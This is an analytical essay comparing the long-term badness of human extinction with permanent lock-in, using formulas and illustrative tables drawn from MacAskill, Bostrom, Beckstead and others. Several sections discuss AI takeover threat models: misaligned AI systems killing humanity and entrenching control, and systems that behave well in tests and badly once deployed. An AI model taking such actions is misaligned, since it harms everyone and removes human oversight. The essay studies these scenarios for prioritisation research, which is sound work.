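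A longer future for life on Earth would help MacAskill's case in two ways. It would give other species more time to evolve intelligence, and according to *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), it would suggest that there were fewer hard steps in the past. But the cause of extinction could weaken his case. His 50% estimate applies to a disaster that spares most mammals, and in a footnote to the version of his essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's habitability.

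### Whether aliens would fill the gap

MacAskill's figure for aliens relies partly on *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson, Martin and colleagues, who try to explain why humans seem to have arrived so early. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long, so if intelligence requires several hard steps, nearly all of it should appear long after today. They propose that "loud" aliens, who spread quickly and never withdraw, will soon fill the universe. After that, no species can evolve in an empty region as humans did, so any species that finds its surroundings empty must be early.

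"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and could meet humanity in about 200 million to two billion years. Humans don't see them because they expand at close to the speed of light, so they have already reached most of the places from which observers could have seen them coming. If this is right, aliens would almost certainly take humanity's place if it went extinct. But the model mainly calculates where loud aliens would be if they are the reason humans appeared so early in the universe's history, and they may not be the reason.

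*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives reasons to expect that no other civilisation exists to replace humanity. Scientists often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for such things as the share of planets with life. The paper instead uses the full range of scientific uncertainty, which covers about 200 orders of magnitude for the origin of life. It finds a 39–85% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The highest figure comes from treating the fact that no one has settled our part of the galaxy as evidence. Unless new civilisations arise later, this leaves a 15–61% chance that there is anyone to replace humanity, and some of those civilisations might never leave their home planets.

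Part of this disagreement is philosophical. MacAskill's other source for the alien figure is a paper by S. Jay Olson that uses the self-indication assumption, which gives a possible universe more weight the more observers it contains. Under this assumption, our existence is evidence that intelligence is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the assumption would overturn their result, but object that it would also make an enormous or infinite universe practically certain, whatever astronomers observed.

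In MacAskill's argument, the chance that another species on Earth would replace humanity is also linked to the chance that aliens would, because if intelligence never returned to Earth, that would suggest it is rare everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve. If it is easy, another species and aliens each have a 90% chance of replacing humanity, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Both chances average 50%, but the chance that aliens replace humanity falls to 18% if no other species on Earth does. Preventing extinction then keeps 41% of its apparent value, instead of the 25% it would keep if the two chances were independent.

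### Whether a replacement makes up for the loss

All these calculations treat civilisations as interchangeable, which many moral views reject. In the Tremlett debate, Lukas Gloor argued that what existing people want for themselves and their loved ones matters morally, and that the size of the future should not simply outweigh it. On a view concerned only with existing people, a civilisation of intelligent raccoons in 300 million years would not benefit the eight billion people who died, so $v$ is zero and the later civilisation does not make extinction any less permanent. The same is true for someone who considers human languages, music and family histories irreplaceable.

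People who care impartially about all minds have to estimate $v$. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether different minds, given good conditions for reflection, would come to accept and act on the correct moral view. If humans, aliens and AI systems mostly would, a replacement might do nearly as well as humanity. If humans would but aliens and AI systems wouldn't, most of the value might be lost even if one of them replaced humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this second possibility is less plausible than people commonly assume, because human preferences are too loose to lead everyone to one specific moral view. People would have to reach it for some other reason, such as the strength of the moral arguments, and aliens might reach it for the same reason. A third possibility is that minds with different preferences hardly ever converge. Most human futures would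 then also fall far short of the best possible, so less value would be lost if aliens replaced humanity.

A replacement would also take a very long time to arrive. Even if intelligence re-evolves after a billion years on average, the chance that it does so within one million years is only 0.1%. Extinction is therefore permanent for practical purposes over the million-year horizon used earlier for regimes. Replacement matters only over hundreds of millions of years, and anyone who uses that horizon has to judge dictatorships by it too. A regime with a mean duration of a million years would, on average, fill nearly two thirds of the next million years but only 0.1% of the next billion. It would be inconsistent to call such a regime permanent on the shorter horizon while using the longer one to argue that extinction is not permanent.

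### AI takeover as a change of control

The replacement argument mostly fails for a takeover by AI. MacAskill expects that AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation of their own even if they killed everyone. They would control the Earth, so no other species could take over, and he thinks they would plausibly keep aliens out as well. After a pandemic that killed all humans, by contrast, another species or aliens might still replace us.

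An AI takeover is a form of lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it. Before a takeover, many groups with different goals might end up in charge of the future, but afterwards only the AI systems are likely to be. A permanent dictatorship narrows the possibilities in the same way, except that the rulers are human.

Riche argues that if aliens would otherwise have created something good in the region, an AI that fills it and creates nothing of value deprives the universe of their future as well as ours. From an impartial standpoint, it would then be better for the AI to destroy itself along with humanity. This conclusion depends on the same uncertain estimates about aliens.

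An AI civilisation might also fail to last. Riche points out in the same post that destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving afterwards, so AI systems may be able to destroy humanity before they can reliably survive the aftermath. Developers may also train them not to care about their own survival. In the post's illustrative scenarios, AI systems with the wrong goals create a space-faring civilisation only half the time. In the other half, a takeover might end in ordinary extinction.

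Estimates of the danger depend heavily on whether surviving AI systems count as a continuation of civilisation. In the Tremlett debate, Moorhouse put the chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, because he counted AI systems as intelligent life. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of passing a point of no return, after which no technological species would ever evolve here again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought that AI successors would probably not matter morally and put the risk at about 90% without a moratorium. Part of the gap comes from what each of them counts as extinction, and part from their disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

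### The wash-out objection

People who treat extinction as a special case often say that nothing else makes a predictable difference to how good the distant future will be. World wars, dictatorships and changes in values may matter enormously for centuries, but on this view their predictable effects eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence skepticism. It allows that today's events will affect the distant future. A battle might change who is born a million years from now, for example, but nobody can say whether that would make the world better or worse.

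*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if this view were right, it would not support all the priorities that its holders usually have. It supports maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. An AI civilisation would count, even if the AI killed humans, because humans built it. A consistent sceptic would therefore have long-term reasons to prevent a pandemic that ended civilisation, but none to prevent an AI takeover. Such a sceptic would not work on AI alignment, which Ord's *The Precipice* ranks as the highest priority, but could still want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the people it would kill.

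Anyone who objects to an AI takeover on long-term grounds has to predict that AI systems would run the future worse than humans would, and for a very long time. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers believe this. But he sees no strong reason why people could justifiably have that view but no view on whether the future would go better if the United States or China came to dominate the world. In both cases, an event this century changes how good civilisation's future is without affecting whether it has one.

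MacAskill and Assadi also reject persistence skepticism itself. Its main support is that history has been in constant flux, but MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. AI-run institutions, or a division of the star systems that nobody can later overturn, could end the flux. He also doubts that the effects of all past events have faded. Inventions made before the Industrial Revolution made later ones arrive sooner, so every subsequent generation was richer than it would otherwise have been.

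Mogensen gave the sceptics' best reason for treating extinction differently. Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, whereas a change in values or institutions may not last unless some event locks it in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

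But preventing extinction is valuable for the very long run only if survival is stable too, since otherwise extinction is only postponed. Many longtermists therefore assume that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall and stay low. Mogensen acknowledged that the case for longtermism arguably depends heavily on this assumption. It implies that something people achieve this century will last, so anyone who accepts it but denies that safety from tyranny could last has to explain why safety from extinction is different.

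### Whether a takeover is worse than permanent human rule

People who group AI takeover with extinction can reply that an AI's values might be much further from ours than any human ruler's. Even a cruel dictator likes some of the things other people like, and may care about friends or children. An AI trained on the wrong goal might pursue something that no human values. MacAskill accepts that human-run futures may resemble one another more than they resemble AI-run ones, but replies that the value of human-run futures would still vary dramatically. A ruler who tortured enemies for entertainment could create a future worse than an empty one.

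The reply is stronger if AI systems have no experiences. Tremlett said that he would count a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems as an extinction scenario. David Manheim, another participant, thought AI without sentience was the most likely default, since nobody knows how to create sentience. If wellbeing is what matters, such a civilisation would have no more value than a dead planet. A sceptic could then oppose a takeover for the same reason they would oppose a pandemic, without judging which civilisations are better. But the AI systems might later build conscious minds, perhaps because they are useful. To be sure that this would never happen, the sceptic has to assume that at least one feature of a civilisation can last indefinitely.

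Defenders of this priority can also argue that an AI takeover would be more likely to last than a human dictatorship. A human dictator depends at first on allies who may rebel, whereas AI systems that had seized the world would not need human helpers for long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a human dictatorship has a 20% chance of becoming permanent and an AI takeover has an 80% chance. The takeover would then be four times as likely to last.

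This advantage disappears once a human regime has machines that reliably enforce its rule, because it then has the same protection. AI rulers might also struggle with a problem that such a regime had solved, which is how to give AI systems the intended goals. A takeover happens because people failed to do this, and AI rulers might likewise fail to pass on their own goals to more capable successors. Several systems with different goals might also seize power together and later fight over it. To prevent these problems, AI rulers could keep exact copies of themselves and forbid further development, but a human regime could do that too.

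The argument that AI takeover would be permanent assumes that machines can keep pursuing the same goals for a very long time. Anyone who accepts this about machines that serve themselves needs a further reason to doubt it about machines that serve a dictator.

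## What ranking follows when permanence is equal

Even if a dictatorship and human extinction would both last forever, the dictatorship might be much less bad, because its subjects could still fall in love, raise children and make music. It might also be more likely than extinction, or easier to prevent. Permanence determines how much of the future an outcome fills, but a ranking also depends on how likely the outcome is, how much value it destroys while it lasts, and how much people can change either one.

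### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates two ways of improving the long-run future. MacAskill and Assadi set the value of an existential catastrophe at zero. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding one and $K$ the average value of the future if people do avoid it, so that the future's expected value is $PK$. If $x$ is some action and $b$ is the baseline, in which the same time or money goes to waste, the gain from $x$ is

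$$P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse given that no catastrophe occurs.

Reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with preventing entrenched power. In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

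| Choice | Chance of avoiding extinction | Value of the future if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. The world is therefore better off without it, even though it would eliminate the risk of extinction.

The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. With an extinction risk above 5%, the world government would be the better choice. It would also be better if its harmful effects faded before filling a fifth of the future, because the average loss would then be under 1%, which is less than the gain in safety. A mild loss can outweigh a small risk of extinction only if the loss lasts for a large part of the future.

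### Bostrom's rule and the assumption behind it

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone following it would choose the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to be a catastrophe. A permanent tyranny that destroyed most of the future's value would be a catastrophe, so the rule does not put preventing extinction ahead of preventing such a tyranny. It ignores only the smaller differences between OK outcomes.

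In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) questioned whether those differences are safe to neglect. Bostrom's case for Maxipok rests on how large the future could be, and Beckstead pointed out that a large future makes every lasting improvement more valuable. Preventing extinction would be the biggest such improvement, but it might not be the best use of effort, because it might be harder to achieve than a smaller improvement or many people might already be working on it.

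In an emailed reply that Beckstead published with the post, Bostrom said that existential risk is a useful concept to the extent that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought extinction fitted this pattern, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track". If futures were spread more evenly, he said, people would need a more complicated calculation. He also accepted that some things, such as global values and coordination, might affect the long-term outcome by degrees.

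MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption Dichotomy. In their strict version, nearly all the probability lies on futures worth almost nothing or futures worth some very large amount, whatever people do. If that is true, no action changes $K$ much, trajectory impact is always close to zero, and only $P$ matters.

### Three defences of the assumption

One defence is that any civilisation above some level of decency would keep improving until it was nearly ideal. A future that reached 1% of the possible value would then reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could also arrange never to hear them.

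A more careful version of this defence relies on wealth. People soon run out of ways to benefit themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's satisfaction is

$$U = \ln x + 0.001\,y,$$

where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on moral causes. They will spend 1,000 on themselves and everything beyond that on the causes. With a fortune of 2,000 they give away half, and with a fortune of a billion they keep only a millionth. Even people with weak moral motives would therefore devote almost all the resources of a very rich future to what they thought was good.

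MacAskill and Assadi object that those in power might be wrong about what is good and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires are also unlimited, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. The desire to be the richest person alive ends once someone achieves it, but if many people share it, they never stop competing.

The second defence is that value has an upper limit that a decent future would easily approach. In one version, the value of an outcome is

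$$V = f\left(\sum_i v_i\right),$$

where $v_i$ is each individual's wellbeing and $f$ rises towards a ceiling, as the function $\tanh$ does. On a scale where $f$ is $\tanh$, a total wellbeing of 2 already gives 96% of the maximum, so making it ten times larger adds only another 4%.

Many people's intuitions support a limit on how much value grows with size. In the debate that Tremlett organised, MacAskill compared a happy, peaceful civilisation confined to the solar system with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value of the certain outcome, yet MacAskill found choosing it problematic.

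But the defence works only if the limit lies in a narrow range. If it is too low, the world is already close to it and survival can add little, and if it is too high, many surviving futures will fall well short of it. A limit may also make little practical difference if the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, for example in alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small change any smooth curve is almost a straight line.

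The third defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. A future devoted to valorium would be enormously good, and nearly every other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

Almost all physically possible arrangements of matter are probably worthless, but the defence needs a claim about how matter is likely to be used. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet companies make cars. Evidence from human experience is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best experiences are far better than typical ones. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which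 suggests that the best experiences might be far better. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so large increases in a stimulus feel much smaller, and pleasure may work the same way.

### Why futures may vary by degrees

Even if valorium exists, several groups may divide the future. Suppose valorium is 1,000 times as valuable as anything else, and the groups who want to produce it control 30% of the star systems. The future would then have about 30% of its possible value, which is neither nearly worthless nor nearly ideal. An action that raised their share to 31% before space settlement began would increase the future's value by about a thirtieth without preventing any catastrophe. A gain this large would be harder to achieve if thousands of independent groups shared the stars, since a change in any one of them would barely affect the total.

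MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be certain of Dichotomy. If Dichotomy is true, the government's 5% loss in Strong World Government isn't real, and only the 1% gain remains. If the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true, a person would have to be more than 80% confident in it to support the government.

A defender could reply that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true. If the future were worth ten times as much in that case, about 29% confidence would be enough. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to hypotheses on which the future was worth a thousand or a billion times as much. Unless one's confidence fell at least as fast as the stakes rose, the most extreme and least supported hypothesis would determine the ranking.

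Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that Maxipok was only ever a heuristic. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the much stronger claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. Showing that exceptions exist doesn't help anyone find them, and a rule that is sometimes wrong can still be useful.

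Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible: most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. That would preserve much of Maxipok, but it wouldn't support putting extinction first. If most of these lock-ins destroy over 90% of the future's value, a permanent one is nearly as bad as extinction, so the more likely of the two is probably the larger risk.

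### A break-even calculation

To compare the two risks directly, let $p_E$ be the chance of extinction and $p_L$ the chance of lock-in. Let $d$ be the share of value that the lock-in destroys while it lasts, compared with what would otherwise have happened, and let $s$ be the share of the future it affects. Finally, let $c$ be the cost of extinction after allowing for any civilisation that later replaces humanity, so that $c = 1$ if nothing does. The expected loss from lock-in is the larger one when

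$$d \times s > c\,\frac{p_E}{p_L}.$$

If extinction has a 1% chance and lock-in a 5% chance, the threshold is 0.2, so a permanent regime would rank above extinction if it destroyed more than a fifth of the future's value. If replacement civilisations reduce the loss from extinction by 75%, the low end of a range that Riche suggested in the Tremlett debate, the threshold falls to 0.05. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

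| Chance of extinction | Chance of lock-in | Cost of extinction | Lock-in ranks higher if $d \times s$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | full | 0.2 |
| 1% | 5% | a quarter | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10% | full | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1% | full | 1 |
| 5% | 5% | a quarter | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | full | 2 |

If the threshold is 1 or more, even a permanent loss of everything valuable would not rank a regime above extinction, because the regime would have to be worse than having no future at all. That is why MacAskill and Mogensen's disagreement about whether extinction or lock-in is more likely matters so much. If extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, as Mogensen was inclined to think, and nothing replaces humanity, only regimes worse than extinction could rank above it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates of this kind, so they would not accept a ranking that depends on them.

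A regime's durability determines the share of the future it affects. Over a million years, a regime with a mean duration of a million years would occupy 63% of the period on average, so it would pass the 0.2 threshold if it destroyed about a third of the value. A regime with a mean duration of 100,000 years would occupy only 10% and could not pass even if it destroyed all the value. The shortest mean duration that could pass is about 200,000 years.

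A regime would still have to last a very long time to meet the lower threshold of 0.05, because the threshold applies only over the hundreds of millions of years that a replacement would probably take to arrive. Over a billion years, the regime would need a mean duration of at least 50 million years.

Classifying AI takeover differently can also reverse the ranking. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, a 5% chance of permanent human dictatorship and a 5% chance that AI systems kill everyone and create a lasting but worthless civilisation. If the takeover counts as extinction, extinction is more likely than lock-in, at 6% to 5%. If it counts as lock-in, lock-in is more likely, at 10% to 1%. The outcomes and their probabilities are the same either way, so it is safer to rank each outcome separately.

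### How much action can achieve

The larger risk is not always the better one to work on. If the same effort would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth but the chance of lock-in by only a fiftieth, the threshold for working on lock-in becomes five times as high. With the original figures, it rises from 0.2 to 1, so preventing extinction would be the better choice unless the lock-in destroyed everything forever.

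MacAskill makes a related comparison between survival and the quality of the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving ($S$) is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing ($F$) is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, as a share of the best that is feasible. Completely solving the first problem would gain $(1-S)F$ and completely solving the second would gain $S(1-F)$, so the second is larger by a factor of

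$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F}.$$

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as it could be, figures close to his own views. On those figures, the factor is 36, and raising the quality of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival. With 95% and 5%, the factor is 361, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801.

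The second problem is larger whenever $S$ is greater than $F$. MacAskill notes in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that if $F$ is 10%, this holds as long as existential risk is below 90%, although the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. He adds in *Better Futures* that a world which only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average, which lowers the value of saving it.

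These factors can easily mislead someone comparing extinction with lock-in. They measure how far the future falls short of the best feasible one, and most of that shortfall might occur without any dictator. If an ordinary future would be worth 10% of the ideal and a dictatorship would reduce that to 5%, the dictatorship would eliminate half the value people would otherwise have had. In the break-even calculation, $d$ is therefore 0.5, however good the ideal might have been. No one knows how to close most of the gap, either. MacAskill considers doubt about whether people can close it the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly comparable priority.

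But he expects improving the future to be much more neglected, because most people already want to avoid being killed. In the Tremlett debate, he noted that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. By that measure, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Tremlett and another commenter doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could support this conclusion.

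Tyler John, another participant, gave a reason to think some work on the future's direction isn't neglected. He somewhat cynically described efforts to change that direction as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, and powerful people already compete hard for power. Neglect is therefore a stronger reason to work on space law than on preventing a coup, because few people work on who should own distant galaxies, while many have strong personal reasons to resist a tyrant.

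### Regimes worse than extinction

A regime that filled the future with suffering could be worse than no future. If the future would otherwise have been worth 1 and the regime makes it worth −1, then $d$ is 2. With a 1% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of lock-in, the regime would rank above extinction if it filled more than a tenth of the future.

Even a small chance of an extreme case can dominate the calculation. Suppose there are 50 equally likely permanent regimes, of which 49 each destroy a tenth of the future's value and one, a regime of torture, has a value of −10. The average loss is about 0.32, which is above the threshold of 0.2, although the loss in 49 of the 50 regimes is well below it. An estimate based on the typical regime would therefore give the wrong ranking.

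The formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* gives every catastrophe a value of zero, so it needs an adjustment to distinguish a universe of torture from an empty one. Maxipok does not distinguish them either, because replacing the first with the second leaves the chance of an OK outcome unchanged. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom called it "obviously important" to make outcomes of negative value less likely, and said that a fuller analysis than the simple concept of existential risk would account for this.

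Views on which good has an upper limit give futures of extreme suffering much more weight. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that such a future becomes ten times as bad with ten times as many victims, even if a utopia doesn't become ten times as good with ten times as many people. About $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, so if a utopia on Earth is already close to the best possible outcome, a universe organised to produce suffering could be over $10^{22}$ times as bad as that utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would make human survival bad on average, and promoting extinction might then be one of the best things anyone could do. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for defending Maxipok by assuming an upper limit, because it leads to the opposite of what the defenders recommend.

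MacAskill gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, perhaps four to ten times as much. But he expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks risks of astronomical suffering are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects, though he is far from certain, that capturing more of the good is generally the higher priority. A contributor to *Discussion Thread*, from the same debate week, thought the future was probably good if civilisation survived, but not robustly so. That contributor considered improving the future more robustly worthwhile, if it can be done, because it helps whether the future would otherwise be good or bad.

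### Mild losses that last forever

A permanent loss of 5% is below the 0.2 threshold, so a lock-in that caused it would rank below extinction if the lock-in had only a 5% chance of happening. The same loss ranks higher in Strong World Government because it is certain there. Mild losses matter most when they are very likely or when people are about to choose them.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest a lower bar for deserving attention at all. They want people who care about the long term to work on "grand challenges", events whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A 5% chance of permanently losing 2% of the future's value would just qualify, though the expected loss would be a tenth of that from a 1% risk of extinction.

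A uniform culture and extreme inequality may often fall into this range. If people in a uniform culture were healthy, free and happy, the loss might be a few per cent, unless the culture had settled on a terrible mistake. Permanent inequality might leave even the poorest better off than most people are today. Someone who values equality for its own sake would still see a large loss, while someone who cares only about total wellbeing might see a small one, or a large one if the rich used their wealth badly. Both outcomes could be as permanent as a dictatorship and still be much less bad.

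### Views that give priority to people already alive

Some people think morality is about those who exist now, and that creating more happy people does not make the world better. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people. Neither the lost future nor a later civilisation affects how bad extinction is, so $c$ stays at 1.

Permanence then has very little influence on the ranking. Suppose the period that matters to people now alive is roughly a century, and a dictatorship makes their lives 30% worse. If the regime has a mean duration of 200 years, it fills about 79% of the century, so $d \times s$ is 0.24. If it lasts forever, the figure is only 0.3, because the thousands or millions of years after the century don't count. Both figures are above 0.2, so lock-in ranks first in both cases when it is five times as likely as extinction.

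Michael St Jules defended a different view in the Tremlett debate, under the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". He doesn't think it is good to ensure that future people exist, but he wants the lives of those who will exist to go well. On this view, preventing extinction saves billions of people, while improving the future could help an astronomical number of descendants. Preventing a permanent bad regime can therefore be far more important than preventing extinction, even if the regime is no more likely.

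MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will be born, so improving the future does not benefit particular people who would otherwise have been worse off. St Jules replied that one can prefer a world with happier people to a world with different, less happy people without thinking either is better than a world where neither group exists.

Mogensen argued that it is hard to consistently treat adding happy people as neutral. The table follows his example. Each number is a person's lifetime wellbeing. A negative number means a life not worth living, and a dash means the person never exists.

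| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B seems better than A, because it avoids a miserable life and adds two good ones. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same people and the same total wellbeing, so a utilitarian would call them equally good too. So if B is better than A, D is too. But D differs from A only by adding a happy person, which is supposed to be neutral. Anyone who keeps the neutral view must reject at least one of the first three comparisons. Lukas Gloor, for example, denied that one can compare C and D without first saying which people already exist. St Jules was willing to doubt that there is any single ranking of outcomes.

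### Whether locked-in societies would keep most of what matters

People who put extinction first can answer that most locked-in societies would still contain much of value. Many people have had good marriages and done satisfying work under dictators. If a permanent dictatorship destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, extinction would still rank first despite their equal permanence, unless the dictatorship were more than ten times as likely.

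The answer is strongest if ordinary human lives account for most of the value at stake. If the future's value grows without limit as people settle more stars, the rulers' use of those stars matters most. A dictator might let everyone on Earth live pleasantly but leave the rest of the galaxy empty or fill it with monuments, which could lose over 99% of the future's value. If value has an upper limit, pleasant lives on Earth count for much more, but the enormous future value that people usually cite when they rank extinction first also shrinks.

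This answer also conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's defence of Maxipok, which holds only if most harmful lock-ins destroy over 90% of the future's value. Anyone who expects locked-in societies to keep most of what matters must accept that futures can be moderately bad, and that trajectory impact can therefore be large.

### Whether anyone can predict which lock-in is better

A different objection is that people can't tell which changes would improve the distant future. Beckstead acknowledged that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. When the US Constitution was written, people could see that it might matter for a very long time, but it would have been hard to say which measures would be best. Extinction is easier to judge, at least for people who think humanity's future is likely to be good.

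Uncertainty about the direction of a change shrinks its expected value. In Strong World Government, suppose people think there is a 70% chance that the government would make the future 5% worse and a 30% chance that it would make it 5% better. The expected loss is then 2%, still more than the 1% gain from preventing extinction. If the chance of the worse outcome is 60%, the loss equals the gain, and below 60% the government is the better choice.

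Some actions don't require anyone to know which permanent constitution would be best, because they leave the decision to people who will know more. MacAskill and Assadi suggest clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions that prevent any one country or company from controlling AGI. Beckstead thought uncertainty favoured broad measures such as better education and better political systems. All of these measures require confidence that people who keep their freedom to choose will, on average, choose better than whoever would otherwise have locked in the future.

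## Using irreversibility to put systemic harms first

Clauses that make treaties expire would protect people's freedom to change course, which many people who prioritise systemic harms also want to protect. They could try to use the extinction-first argument themselves, since irreversibility might be a reason to put systemic harms first if AI can entrench power permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for putting systemic harms first, but they don't base it on irreversibility.

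### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor list eleven systemic harms. These are entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentrated power, loss of social trust, a polluted information supply, a weaker free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They argue that if AI is normal technology, these harms become "far more important" than catastrophic ones, because the systemic ones come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it brought rapid urbanisation, exploitation and harsh working conditions, and helped give rise to industrial capitalism and socialism.

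They also think these harms are "unlikely to be existential", though extremely serious, so permanence can't be their reason for ranking them first. The ranking depends instead on their view of the catastrophic risks. They expect a mix of regulation, market pressure and better defences to deal with accidents, arms races and misuse. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative risk.

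Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the same class as the asteroid because the usual scenarios rest on assumptions that research could test. In one example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that an organisation would try out such a system on minor tasks long before trusting it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would shut it down. A system might also behave well in tests and badly later,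 but they regard this as an engineering problem.

Their later writing qualifies the forecast more than the ranking. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) maintained that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. Narayanan (2026) was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and saying that people should take that possibility seriously. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study that possibility, among other things. None of the four theses setting out their worldview mentions irreversibility, though one describes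 existing institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform.

Permanence does come up in an exchange between Kapoor and Narayanan and the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that attempts to limit who has powerful AI would have to keep escalating, and could become "a permanent expansion of government powers". They use irreversibility to argue against a particular precaution, not to rank harms. The history they give of such restrictions is mixed. The US government's surveillance powers grew after terrorists began using dynamite, but its attempt to restrict encryption software ended after court rulings and executive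 action.

### The argument in its strong form

Someone who shares their priorities could defend them in another way:

1. Irreversible losses deserve priority over losses from which people can recover.
2. Power entrenched through AI can be as irreversible as human extinction.
3. Such entrenchment is more likely than extinction.
4. Therefore, preventing entrenched power should come first.

Premise 1 is plausible only if "priority" means extra weight. If every irreversible loss outranked every reversible one, saving an obscure dialect would come before preventing a war from which a country could recover. But if irreversibility only adds weight, the conclusion also depends on how much value the entrenched power would destroy, as the break-even calculation showed.

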